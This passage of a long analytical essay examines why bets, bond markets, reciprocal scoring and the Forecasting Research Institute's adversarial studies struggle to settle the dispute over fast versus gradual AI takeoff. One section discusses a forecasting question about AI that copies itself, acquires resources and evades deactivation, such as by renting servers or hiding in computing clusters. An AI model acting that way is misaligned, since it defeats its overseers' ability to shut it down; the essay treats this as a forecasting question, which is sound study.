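Before the contest, Yudkowsky wrote on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the bet had settled "from our own viewpoints", and he hoped they would write it up. Christiano's statement of September 2026 gives no new odds on a jump, so it does not show whether he ever raised his estimate from 30 to 50 percent.

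## Bets that settle too late to matter

The Olympiad question was a leftover. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky stressed that the two men had reached it only after he had named several events that looked likelier in Christiano's world than in his own. He listed three:

- programmers of average skill earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends
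- someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model

Christiano disowned two of these. He did not expect many programmers ever to earn that much. He thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after humanity had already faced the danger from misaligned AI, and he assumed Yudkowsky also expected society to eventually spend far more than that. He suggested a softer version about $1 billion training runs, assuming he considered them much more likely than Yudkowsky did. It would not have refuted anyone's worldview, but Christiano thinks evidence usually weakens worldviews modestly and seldom falsifies them. He was happy to bet on the remaining prediction, the doubling, if they could find workable terms.

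### When the doubling would pay out

Suppose Christiano is right and world output follows a smooth hyperbola, reaching infinity at some date T:

$$Y(t) = \frac{C}{T-t}.$$

Output doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so a four-year doubling starts with eight years left and ends with four. The first one-year doubling ends with one year left. Growth in the year that ends with R years left is 1/R.

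| Years left at year's end | Growth in that year | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9% | last year below 10% |
| 5 | 20% | |
| 4 | 25% | first four-year doubling complete |
| 2 | 50% | |
| 1 | 100% | first one-year doubling complete |

Christiano would win four years before the curve breaks down, after seven years in which growth had never dropped below 10 percent. By then it would already be obvious that AI was transforming the economy gradually. This is a generous case. In a comment on the 2021 discussions, Christiano said that if powerful AI arrived within ten years, he would expect the takeoff to last about a year and very likely more than two months, with no time for big, broad effects beforehand. In that case, he would lose the bet even if AI had passed through every intermediate stage.

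Yudkowsky would win even later. If the world ends as abruptly as he expects, he wins when nobody is left to pay or collect. Otherwise he has to wait for the deadline, which was 2045 in Christiano's proposal. A later deadline would have made Christiano more confident and a win even harder for Yudkowsky.

Christiano tried to fix this with an early payout. Yudkowsky would win as soon as there seemed to be too little time left before the end for four years of rapid growth, for instance if output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. On the smooth hyperbola, those two growth rates are nine years apart, so the trigger detects a break from that path. But it could pay the wrong person. If growth runs at 3, 3, 9 and then 50 percent, output has risen by 73 percent in four years and Yudkowsky gets paid. If output grows by another 50 percent the next year,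 it has more than doubled in four years without ever doubling in one, and Christiano would have won the original bet. Christiano found it unsatisfying to wait until right before the end and then pay out on somewhat arbitrary conditions. He was open to better conditions, but neither man found any.

The doubling also depends on much more than AI's abilities, so Christiano could lose because of slow permits, for example. According to Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, output can double in four years only if people choose to develop a sufficiently powerful but not yet superintelligent AI, businesses use it widely, regulators let them, and the whole process takes long enough.

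### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Even when two people clearly disagree about an event, the winner may have no use for the money. It is worthless if AI kills everyone, and if AI makes everyone very rich, another thousand dollars hardly matters. The bet may also tie up their stakes for years, when the money could be earning a return elsewhere.

The problem with the value of money has a simple formal version. Suppose a bettor gives an event probability p. She wins w dollars if it happens and loses s dollars if it doesn't. Let v₁ be what an extra dollar is worth to her if the event happens, and v₀ what it is worth if it doesn't. For stakes that are small compared with her wealth, she gains from the bet if

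$$p\,w\,v_1 > (1-p)\,s\,v_0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{s}{w} < \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{v_1}{v_0}.$$

The odds a person accepts show us only the product of the odds she gives an event and the relative value of money to her if it happens. A woman who thinks transformative AI is 50 percent likely by some date, but would value money a tenth as much afterwards, will accept the same odds as a man who thinks it is 9 percent likely and would value money just as much. If she expects to be ten times as rich, and the value of a dollar falls with the square of her income (a common assumption in economics), her odds will look like those of someone who thinks it is 1 percent likely. If she expects to be dead, she won't bet on transformative AI at any odds.

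A bet can reduce this distortion by paying out early in the transition. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen agreed in August 2026 to stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, at any time up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its earlier peak. At four-to-one odds, the break-even probability is 20 percent. Under the squared rule, someone 15 percent richer would value a dollar about 24 percent less, which raises the break-even probability only to about 25 percent. If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, where it might be worth more than usual by then.

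The terms also close several loopholes. They use the earlier peak as the baseline, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as population, and the bet settles as soon as official statistics show a qualifying quarter. The bettors don't put money in escrow, so their stakes aren't locked up, but each winner has to trust the loser to pay.

This is a good bet between people who expect explosive growth soon and people who don't, but it does little to settle the older dispute, because Yudkowsky's main forecast never includes a year of 15 percent growth. He and an economist who thinks AI will be an ordinary technology would both back Moll's side. If Moll wins in early 2034, gradualists with short timelines will have lost some credibility, but the result won't favor Yudkowsky over someone who expected very little from AI.

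### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets on the end of the world could not collect after winning, so the obvious fix is to pay them in advance. Caplan, an economist with a perfect record in public bets, gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). If misaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended as long as there are biological humans on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

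Yudkowsky can spend the $100 whether or not he is right. Suppose he puts the chance of doom at d and discounts future money at a real rate r, meaning after inflation. He gains from the deal if

$$100 > \frac{(1-d)\times 200}{(1+r)^{13}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > 1-\frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

| Real discount rate | Chance of doom above which accepting pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
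| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Whether the bet's terms are favourable depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3 percent, they favour someone who puts the probability of doom above about 27 percent. For anyone who would otherwise borrow at 6 percent above inflation, the terms are attractive even if there is no danger at all. Caplan described his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how, apart from the publicity, the bet differed from any other loan.

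Nobody can infer Yudkowsky's probability from his accepting the bet either. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one of them against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning. So he asked whether he could use both streaks to save the world, and emphasised that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. His lost bet on AlphaGo does support one of his later claims, since the program evidently surprised him as much as anyone.

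Prepayment moves the risk to the lender. Caplan also needs Yudkowsky to be alive, solvent and willing in 2030, or to have heirs who honour the debt. If c is the chance that the money never comes despite the world's survival, Caplan gains at a 3 percent discount rate only if

$$(1-d)(1-c) > 0.73.$$

A 27 percent chance of default is as bad for the optimist as a 27 percent chance of doom. One commenter thought the biggest factor in the bet's value was whether the two bettors would remember and bother to settle. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was linked to his beliefs, and a person who expects the world to end does have less reason to save for 2030. Escrow would remove this risk but defeat the purpose of the bet, because the pessimist would have to lock away $200 to receive $100.

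Bets in which the optimist pays the pessimist in advance have spread a little. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* sets out this rule, and Greg Colbourn took $250 on those terms, with $500 to be repaid in 2030 if the world has not ended. Colbourn later made a similar bet in which the €10,000 advance went to PauseAI, a campaign group he supports. For someone who wants to prevent the disaster, that is a better use of the money than spending it before the end. Other people with short timelines have refused such offers because they could borrow from a bank at a low interest rate instead of agreeing to pay back double.

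Paying the money upfront does not let both sides get credit for being right. If humanity survives until 2030, everyone can see that Caplan won, but nobody will be left to see it if Yudkowsky wins. If Yudkowsky had put the chance of doom at 27 percent and Caplan had put it close to zero, survival would provide a little under half a bit of evidence in Caplan's favor. The same asymmetry spoiled a bet that a reader proposed after Yudkowsky tentatively guessed that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars went on general sale. The bet was on whether at least a month would pass between the first such car and the end of humanity.

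A win for Caplan wouldn't reveal anything about continuity either, because the bet is about how soon AI becomes deadly. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2029 after several years of visible, gradual acceleration could take Yudkowsky's side, and someone who expects the world to survive past 2030 and then see a sudden jump in 2035 could take Caplan's. Caplan's $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky has a similar limitation. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins if AI dramatically changes the world economy by the end of 2044, for good or ill, with Caplan judging whether it plausibly did.

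Prepayment works for doom bets because one of the outcomes is normal life. Caplan's repayment is due in an ordinary world, where $200 buys what it always did. If Christiano had prepaid Yudkowsky in a bet on the four-year doubling, he would have been repaid only when the economy was growing by 25 percent a year and, by his own account, AI was about to take over most research. He would have had little use for the money by then. Whoever is paid later has the same problem in any bet where both outcomes are transformations.

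### Seven milestones from 2022

Another repair is to bet on something that happens earlier and seems to lead toward the event people care about. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to a post that put more than a 30 percent chance on extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen in time:

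- a model scores above 80 percent on every subject in the MMLU exam
- a laboratory trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or with $1 billion worth of hardware
- a model scores above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a model solves more than 80 percent of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt
- an AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad
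- a robot unloads a dishwasher reliably at close to human speed
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

People could bet at even odds with a deadline of January 2026, or put up $3,000 to win $1,000 with a deadline of January 2030, and two people accepted.

Critics pointed out that the longer bet was a poor investment even for someone sure of winning. A gain of $1,000 on $3,000 over almost eight years is just under 4 percent a year, and one critic noted that index funds would probably return more. The bet also made sense only for someone who thought the milestones were more than 75 percent likely, while the post's estimate for dangerous AI was only 30 percent. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who believed the post should give them a much higher probability than 30 percent. He and Besiroglu were willing to split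 the bet into a series of two-year contracts to keep people interested over such long periods.

Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023, less than a year after offering the bet. Besiroglu conceded that December, also before the deadline. In a retrospective comment, Barnett called it a bad bet even for people with long timelines, because anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor. For instance, a model can get 25 percent on MMLU by guessing, and the trend already pointed to scores above 90 percent within a few years.

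The proxies solved the timing problem, because the bet produced a clear loser while everyone could still use the money and change their plans. But people on different sides of the takeoff dispute disagreed about what the milestones were proxies for, as Barnett himself had pointed out. If a fast takeoff needs only a small "seed" AI that can rewrite its own code, a system that passes most of these tests might be quite close to transforming the world. It may still be very far from doing so if that requires AI that can do a wide range of human work. Barnett held the second view, and said that machines had been beating benchmarks since 2012 without reshaping the economy.

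The robot and car milestones would also be hard to interpret if AI failed to meet them. Barnett and Besiroglu would have been baffled by AGI that arrived before machines could wash dishes. The original post's writer could easily imagine it. He thought a system might be superb at writing software and pursuing goals, and so able to improve itself, while understanding the physical world not much better than systems did in 2022. On that view, a failure to meet the robotics milestones would be little evidence of safety. The concessions are good evidence that Barnett and Besiroglu had underestimated AI, but they don't show whether the next stage will be gradual, because any conclusion drawn from the milestones depends on an assumption about takeoff.

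### Interest rates as a standing bet

Financial markets avoid some of these problems because investors don't have to hold a position to the end. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 forum post that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

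The reasoning starts with saving. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to pay more. A standard approximation for the real interest rate is

$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2.$$

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and σ is the uncertainty about growth. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and uncertainty is ignored, growth of 2 percent with no extinction risk gives a rate of 3 percent. The rate rises to 31 percent if growth is 30 percent, or to 13 percent if growth stays at 2 percent but the annual chance of extinction is 10 percent. Share prices are less useful because fast growth may raise them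 while extinction risk lowers them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

In March 2026, Halperin still thought market prices did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations for AI. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise since the pandemic, and that heavy borrowing by AI companies may have added to it. He took the rate level as evidence against growth of 30 percent a year in the near future, but said growth of 5 percent would be hard to detect from interest rates at all.

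A bond price has the same ambiguity as a bettor's odds, since it combines probabilities with the value of money. Suppose investors see a chance q that a dollar will be worthless by the time the bond matures, because everyone is either dead or living in limitless abundance. They will then pay only 1 − q of the ordinary price. If the 30-year rate would otherwise be 2 percent, it becomes

$$1.02\times(1-q)^{-1/30} - 1,$$

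which is 2.8 percent for q = 20 percent, 4.4 percent for q = 50 percent and about 10 percent for q = 90 percent. A rate of 2.75 percent is thus hard to square with near-certainty, but it could easily conceal a one-in-five chance, because nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI. Shorter bonds give a sharper test of short timelines. A 20 percent chance within ten years would add about 2.3 percentage points to the ten-year rate.

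Economists also dispute whether interest rates should rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly creates new things worth buying, people may want to save for them, and a future dollar keeps more of its value. Another objection is that people who fear extinction might not spend more now if they plan around the futures in which they survive, since their savings matter only in those.

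Caleb Maresca's model reverses the prediction. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. AI shifts wealth toward owners of risky assets. People who depend on wages have more to fear, so they want safe bonds, and their demand pushes the rate down. But if households save to compete for a larger share of the wealth AI will create, one-year rates can reach 10 to 16 percent.

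*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) measures how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases for which forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier, and yields barely moved around the 13 for which they moved it later.

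The simple saving argument predicts the reverse if faster AI progress means faster growth or a greater danger of extinction. In a basic model of the kind Chow and his co-authors use, each release would have reduced either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi considered these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, so they looked at other explanations. One is Maresca's. Another is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of what they gain. A third is that faster growth would make US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

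The result held with controls for economic news and market volatility. Leaving out any two or three releases did not change its direction, although leaving out certain combinations made it statistically insignificant. The finding suggests that investors take large effects from AI seriously. It also makes low rates much harder to interpret as a forecast that nothing dramatic is coming, because good news about AI appears to push rates down.

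The interest-rate paper has changed in response to such doubts. Its June 2026 version, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, finds that medium-term real rates are higher in countries with higher expected and actual growth. It also acknowledges that uncertainty about AI could lower rates by making people save more, and its appendix lists models in which rates stay flat or fall even when people expect rapid growth. The cross-country evidence supports the usual link between growth and interest rates, but it comes from ordinary growth. The dispute is about whether the link would hold in a transformation unlike anything in the data.

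Even if the link holds, the market may help only one side of the takeoff debate. An investor who expects transformative AI can bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds short, and she will profit once other investors agree with her, even if the AI has not yet arrived. That works well if the evidence builds up over several years, as Christiano expects. If most people see nothing unusual until the last day, as Yudkowsky expects, rates will not move in time and she will die before her bet makes money. And because the two kinds of ending affect rates in the same direction, nobody could tell from a sudden rise which one investors expected.

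### Betting on what others will say

People can also make bets settle sooner by betting on opinions. One trader on the Olympiad market had pushed the price down from 58 to 40 percent, which he considered a bargain, but complained that his play money would probably be tied up for years. Manifold's staff suggested small interest-free loans, loans against the value of long-term positions, and a fee on idle cash to discourage people from holding it. They also suggested a second market on what the first market's price would be on 1 April 2022. That market would settle within weeks, and a trader could win by correctly predicting how others would trade, whatever happened at the Olympiad.

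Reciprocal scoring applies a similar idea to questions that may never settle usefully. Organisers divide forecasters into two panels that cannot communicate and ask both for, say, the probability that a four-year doubling of world output will come before a one-year doubling. They score each forecaster the same week on how close her answer is to the other panel's median. If the penalty is the squared error, her best strategy is to report her expected value for that median.

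The method is meant to work because a forecaster who knows nothing about the individuals on the other panel can base her prediction only on the question itself. If the other panel's members are capable and trying hard to be accurate, the best way to predict their answer is to work out a good answer herself. Two large panels that do this independently should arrive at similar figures, and random mistakes should mostly cancel out in the medians.

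But the method rewards agreement, and people can agree on a mistake. Shared errors don't cancel out, and everyone on both panels could say 50 percent without thinking about the question and get a perfect score. Suppose a forecaster gives the four-year doubling a 20 percent chance and expects the other panel's median to be 65 percent. If she is right about the panel, she gets no penalty for reporting 65 percent and a penalty of 0.45², or about 0.2, for reporting what she believes. The rule therefore discourages the sort of answer that Yudkowsky would give if scored against a panel of gradualists, or Christiano if scored against a panel of Yudkowsky's followers.

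Organisers can partly correct for this by choosing panellists who have done well on questions with known answers. This would be sensible in most fields, but here it assumes that skill at predicting the next few years carries over to the takeoff, although both men extrapolate much the same trends until then. The panels' results depend on what forecasters currently think, not on how AI will develop. Whatever the panels report is therefore about equally likely under both views of takeoff, and provides almost no evidence about which is right.

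## Organised searches for near-term questions that would change minds

During a few days of online argument, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their predictions would differ. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has organised the same kind of search with paid participants, moderators and a way to score the questions.

The institute's studies concern the risk that AI destroys humanity, of which takeoff is only one component. Someone can expect a discontinuous takeoff with little danger or a gradual one with great danger, so the results cannot show which view of takeoff is right. But the two disputes have a similar structure. In its first large study, in 2022, AI experts and skilled general forecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI and still disagreed about extinction.

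### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting competitions. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The search for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

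The work ran through April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might divide them.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The discussions seem to have caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could list the other's best arguments in a closing survey,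 so misunderstanding doesn't explain the continued disagreement well.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't change many minds either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify.

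### How far a question would move one person

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions. They turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four questions about an hour each. For every question, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, since the two chances of catastrophe, weighted by how likely the event was, must average out to the participant's original forecast.

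Their measure for one person is the *value of information*. If C is the event in the question and U is the catastrophe, it equals

$$P(C)\,D\big(P(U\mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not }C)\,D\big(P(U\mid \text{not }C)\,\|\,P(U)\big),$$

where D is the same divergence that gave the expected yield of a bet. It is large only if the event is reasonably likely and would also change the person's mind.

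Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If one does, she would raise her forecast to 28 percent, and if none does, she has to lower it to 15.7 percent. She would gain 0.026 bit of information from the first result and 0.009 bit from the second, so she expects to gain 0.015 bit. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give her an expected 0.72 bit. The question therefore provides about 2 percent of the information she would expect from a perfect answer, which would have placed it among the concerned group's best questions.

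The comparison with an oracle is needed because the sceptics' low absolute scores partly follow from their low starting forecasts. Someone with a forecast of 0.1 percent would expect to gain only 0.011 bit from the oracle, since it would almost certainly confirm what she already believes. She also can't coherently see more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising her forecast above 1 percent.

The scores were still low as a share of the maximum. The best question for the concerned group as a whole was worth 2.4 percent of a perfect answer to its median member, and the best question for the sceptics was worth 1.2 percent to theirs. When each participant was matched with their own most informative question, the median rose to 5 percent for the concerned group and almost 10 percent for the sceptics.

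### How far a question would narrow a gap

A question can move two people a long way without bringing them closer together, so the project had a separate measure, the *value of discrimination*. It starts from how much each of the two would gain, in forecasting score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts a and b, the two gains add up to

$$(a-b)\,\log_2\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}.$$

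The value of discrimination is how much this sum is expected to shrink when the question resolves. A negative value means the pair should expect to end up further apart.

The project's best question was whether an evaluator would find dangerous autonomous abilities in an AI by the end of 2030. The table works through this question for Blake and Yael (both aliases), the middle pair of the 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

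| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Disagreement in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.64 |
| If the evaluator finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.31 |
| If not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 1.33 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael 31.5 percent. The organisers combined these into 22 percent by taking the geometric mean of the odds. At that probability, expected disagreement falls from 1.64 to 1.55 bits, or by just over 5 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as closing 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 1 point.

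Even this modest narrowing depends on whose probability of the finding we use. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because her two possible forecasts must average out to her present one. The expected gap does not shrink at all if we use her 31.5 percent, and shrinks by about 1.8 points if we use Blake's 15 percent. The pair can therefore expect to get closer only to the extent that Yael overestimates how likely the finding is.

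A question can score highly on this measure. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two imaginary people, one who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and another who puts it at 40 percent. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but the first gives such growth a 1 percent chance and the second gives it 44 percent. Learning whether it happens would remove 99 percent of their disagreement. A single question works that well only when the whole dispute is about a near-term event, which was not true of the real participants' dispute.

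### What the evaluator has to find

The question resolves as yes if METR (called ARC Evals when the question was written) or a project with similar aims concludes by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation when operating "in the wild". An AI that breaks out of a test environment once would not be enough, because the evaluator has to find all three abilities.

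The condition about deactivation is ambiguous. It could mean that an AI rents servers from several cloud companies and starts a new copy whenever somebody shuts one down, or that it breaks into secure computing clusters and hides there. The second is much harder, particularly for a large model that needs specialised hardware. One sceptic also objected that the abilities might exist "only barely", and that a positive finding would prompt people to work harder on safeguards.

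For 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question narrowed the gap most. The next most successful question came first for only seven pairs. But most of the narrowing comes from the case where the evaluator finds nothing. In that case, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25 to about 23 percent, because years of progress would have passed without the abilities appearing. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1 percent chance.

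The timing problem applies here too. The question could resolve "yes" on any day before the deadline, but it cannot resolve "no" until the end of 2030. A "no" is the outcome most likely to reduce the disagreement, and it would come too late for anyone who expects transformative AI before 2030.

### Growth, self-improvement and trusted opinions

The next table gives the results for some of the other questions. Unless it states otherwise, the event has to happen by 2030.

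| Event | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Effect on the middle pair's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% less |
| An AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 2% | 1.6% less |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% less |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 5.3% more |
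| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 10.3% more |

The top two events bear most directly on the takeoff dispute, because both would suggest that the feedback loop had begun to run quickly. Nearly everyone agreed that they would be bad signs. The efficiency question is also close to a question about discontinuity, since a hundredfold gain in a month would be far ahead of any earlier trend. It narrowed the gap between the two groups only slightly, because both thought such a gain unlikely and would not change their views much if it didn't happen.

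A question about economic growth was much less useful, because growth of 4 percent would not change the median forecast in either group. Several participants pointed out that the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s, and others saw little connection between growth and AI risk.

Growth of 15 percent would make ten of the 22 more worried and eight less worried, and would not change the views of the other four. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought that if humanity had lived through such a year, people must have found a way to control AI. This limits what Christiano's economic test could achieve outside the takeoff debate, because people who all accepted that a four-year doubling had come first might still draw opposite conclusions about the danger.

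Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, four of the five alignment researchers in the last row, have already appeared in the takeoff debate. If three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, while most sceptics' estimates would not change. Both groups expected to learn most from people who already thought as they did. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more in 2030. If someone whose reasoning they trusted changed their mind, there would presumably be evidence that participants would find convincing too, so they probably didn't mean that they would simply defer to these people.

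### The tournament's first results

All 11 sceptics came from an earlier and larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded participants for accuracy and persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

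By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the results with the forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on the four AI benchmarks.

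| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's 8 percent. The gold medal favoured the experts over the superforecasters by 1.9 bits, almost twice the margin by which it favoured Yudkowsky over Christiano. If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65, or six bits. They are far from independent, so the true figure is much lower, but it still favours the experts, who were more worried about AI.

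That advantage disappears across all 38 questions, on which the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

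That result is only weak evidence against the worried side. A score that combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons is a poor test of whether someone understands AI, and four related benchmarks are too few to provide a better one. The experts' lead on the AI questions is also weak evidence about takeoff, because those questions covered only how fast AI improved.

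The superforecasters' errors weaken one argument for siding with the sceptics. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project, one reader argued that if a case for danger cannot persuade smart people chosen for their predictive records, that is a very strong signal that the case is not good enough. Another reader suggested that the worried side needs long arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Long arguments about the future do usually fail. However, the superforecasters earned their records mainly on geopolitical questions that settled within two years, and on AI questions they gave the actual results an average probability of about 10 percent.

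Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A tournament like this mostly tests how well people extend trends a few years ahead, which both sides of the takeoff dispute already do.

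### Extreme forecasts about distant years

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the same participants' forecasts about the near and distant future. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. They also overestimated how much long-term risk other people would see in AI.

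Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence, and who do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. They may well be right, but Yudkowsky's view would produce the same pattern in someone who was reasoning well. A person who expects ordinary progress until a sudden break should make short-range forecasts like everyone else's and extreme long-range ones. The pattern could therefore come from either motivated reasoning or a sincere belief in discontinuity.

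The participants' misjudgement of other people's forecasts is better evidence of bias, because the discontinuous view does not imply that others share it. This misjudgement would also have lowered their scores under reciprocal scoring. Still, people often overestimate how many others agree with them, and those who do are not necessarily wrong about the world.

### Takeoff inside the risk forecasts

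No question in the 2023 project was about whether a four-year doubling would precede a one-year doubling, but the answers suggest that the length of the takeoff accounts for much of the disagreement about risk. The concerned group gave an 88 percent chance, and the sceptics a 90 percent chance, that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

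The sceptics thus imagined a transition lasting more than three centuries, beside which Christiano's slow takeoff looks almost instantaneous. They gave several reasons:

- A long tail of important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars.
- Robots might lag far behind thinking machines.
- Society might decide not to deploy powerful AI, or might find it too expensive.

The groups agreed much more closely on whether AI would eventually turn out badly. The concerned group estimated a 40 percent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics estimated 30 percent. They disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group placed nearly all its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the whole millennium. Questions that resolve by 2030 could hardly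 have settled that disagreement. A sceptic who expects the transition to take until 2450 should not be surprised whether or not something as mild as 4 percent growth occurs by then.

### Did the participants know what would move them?

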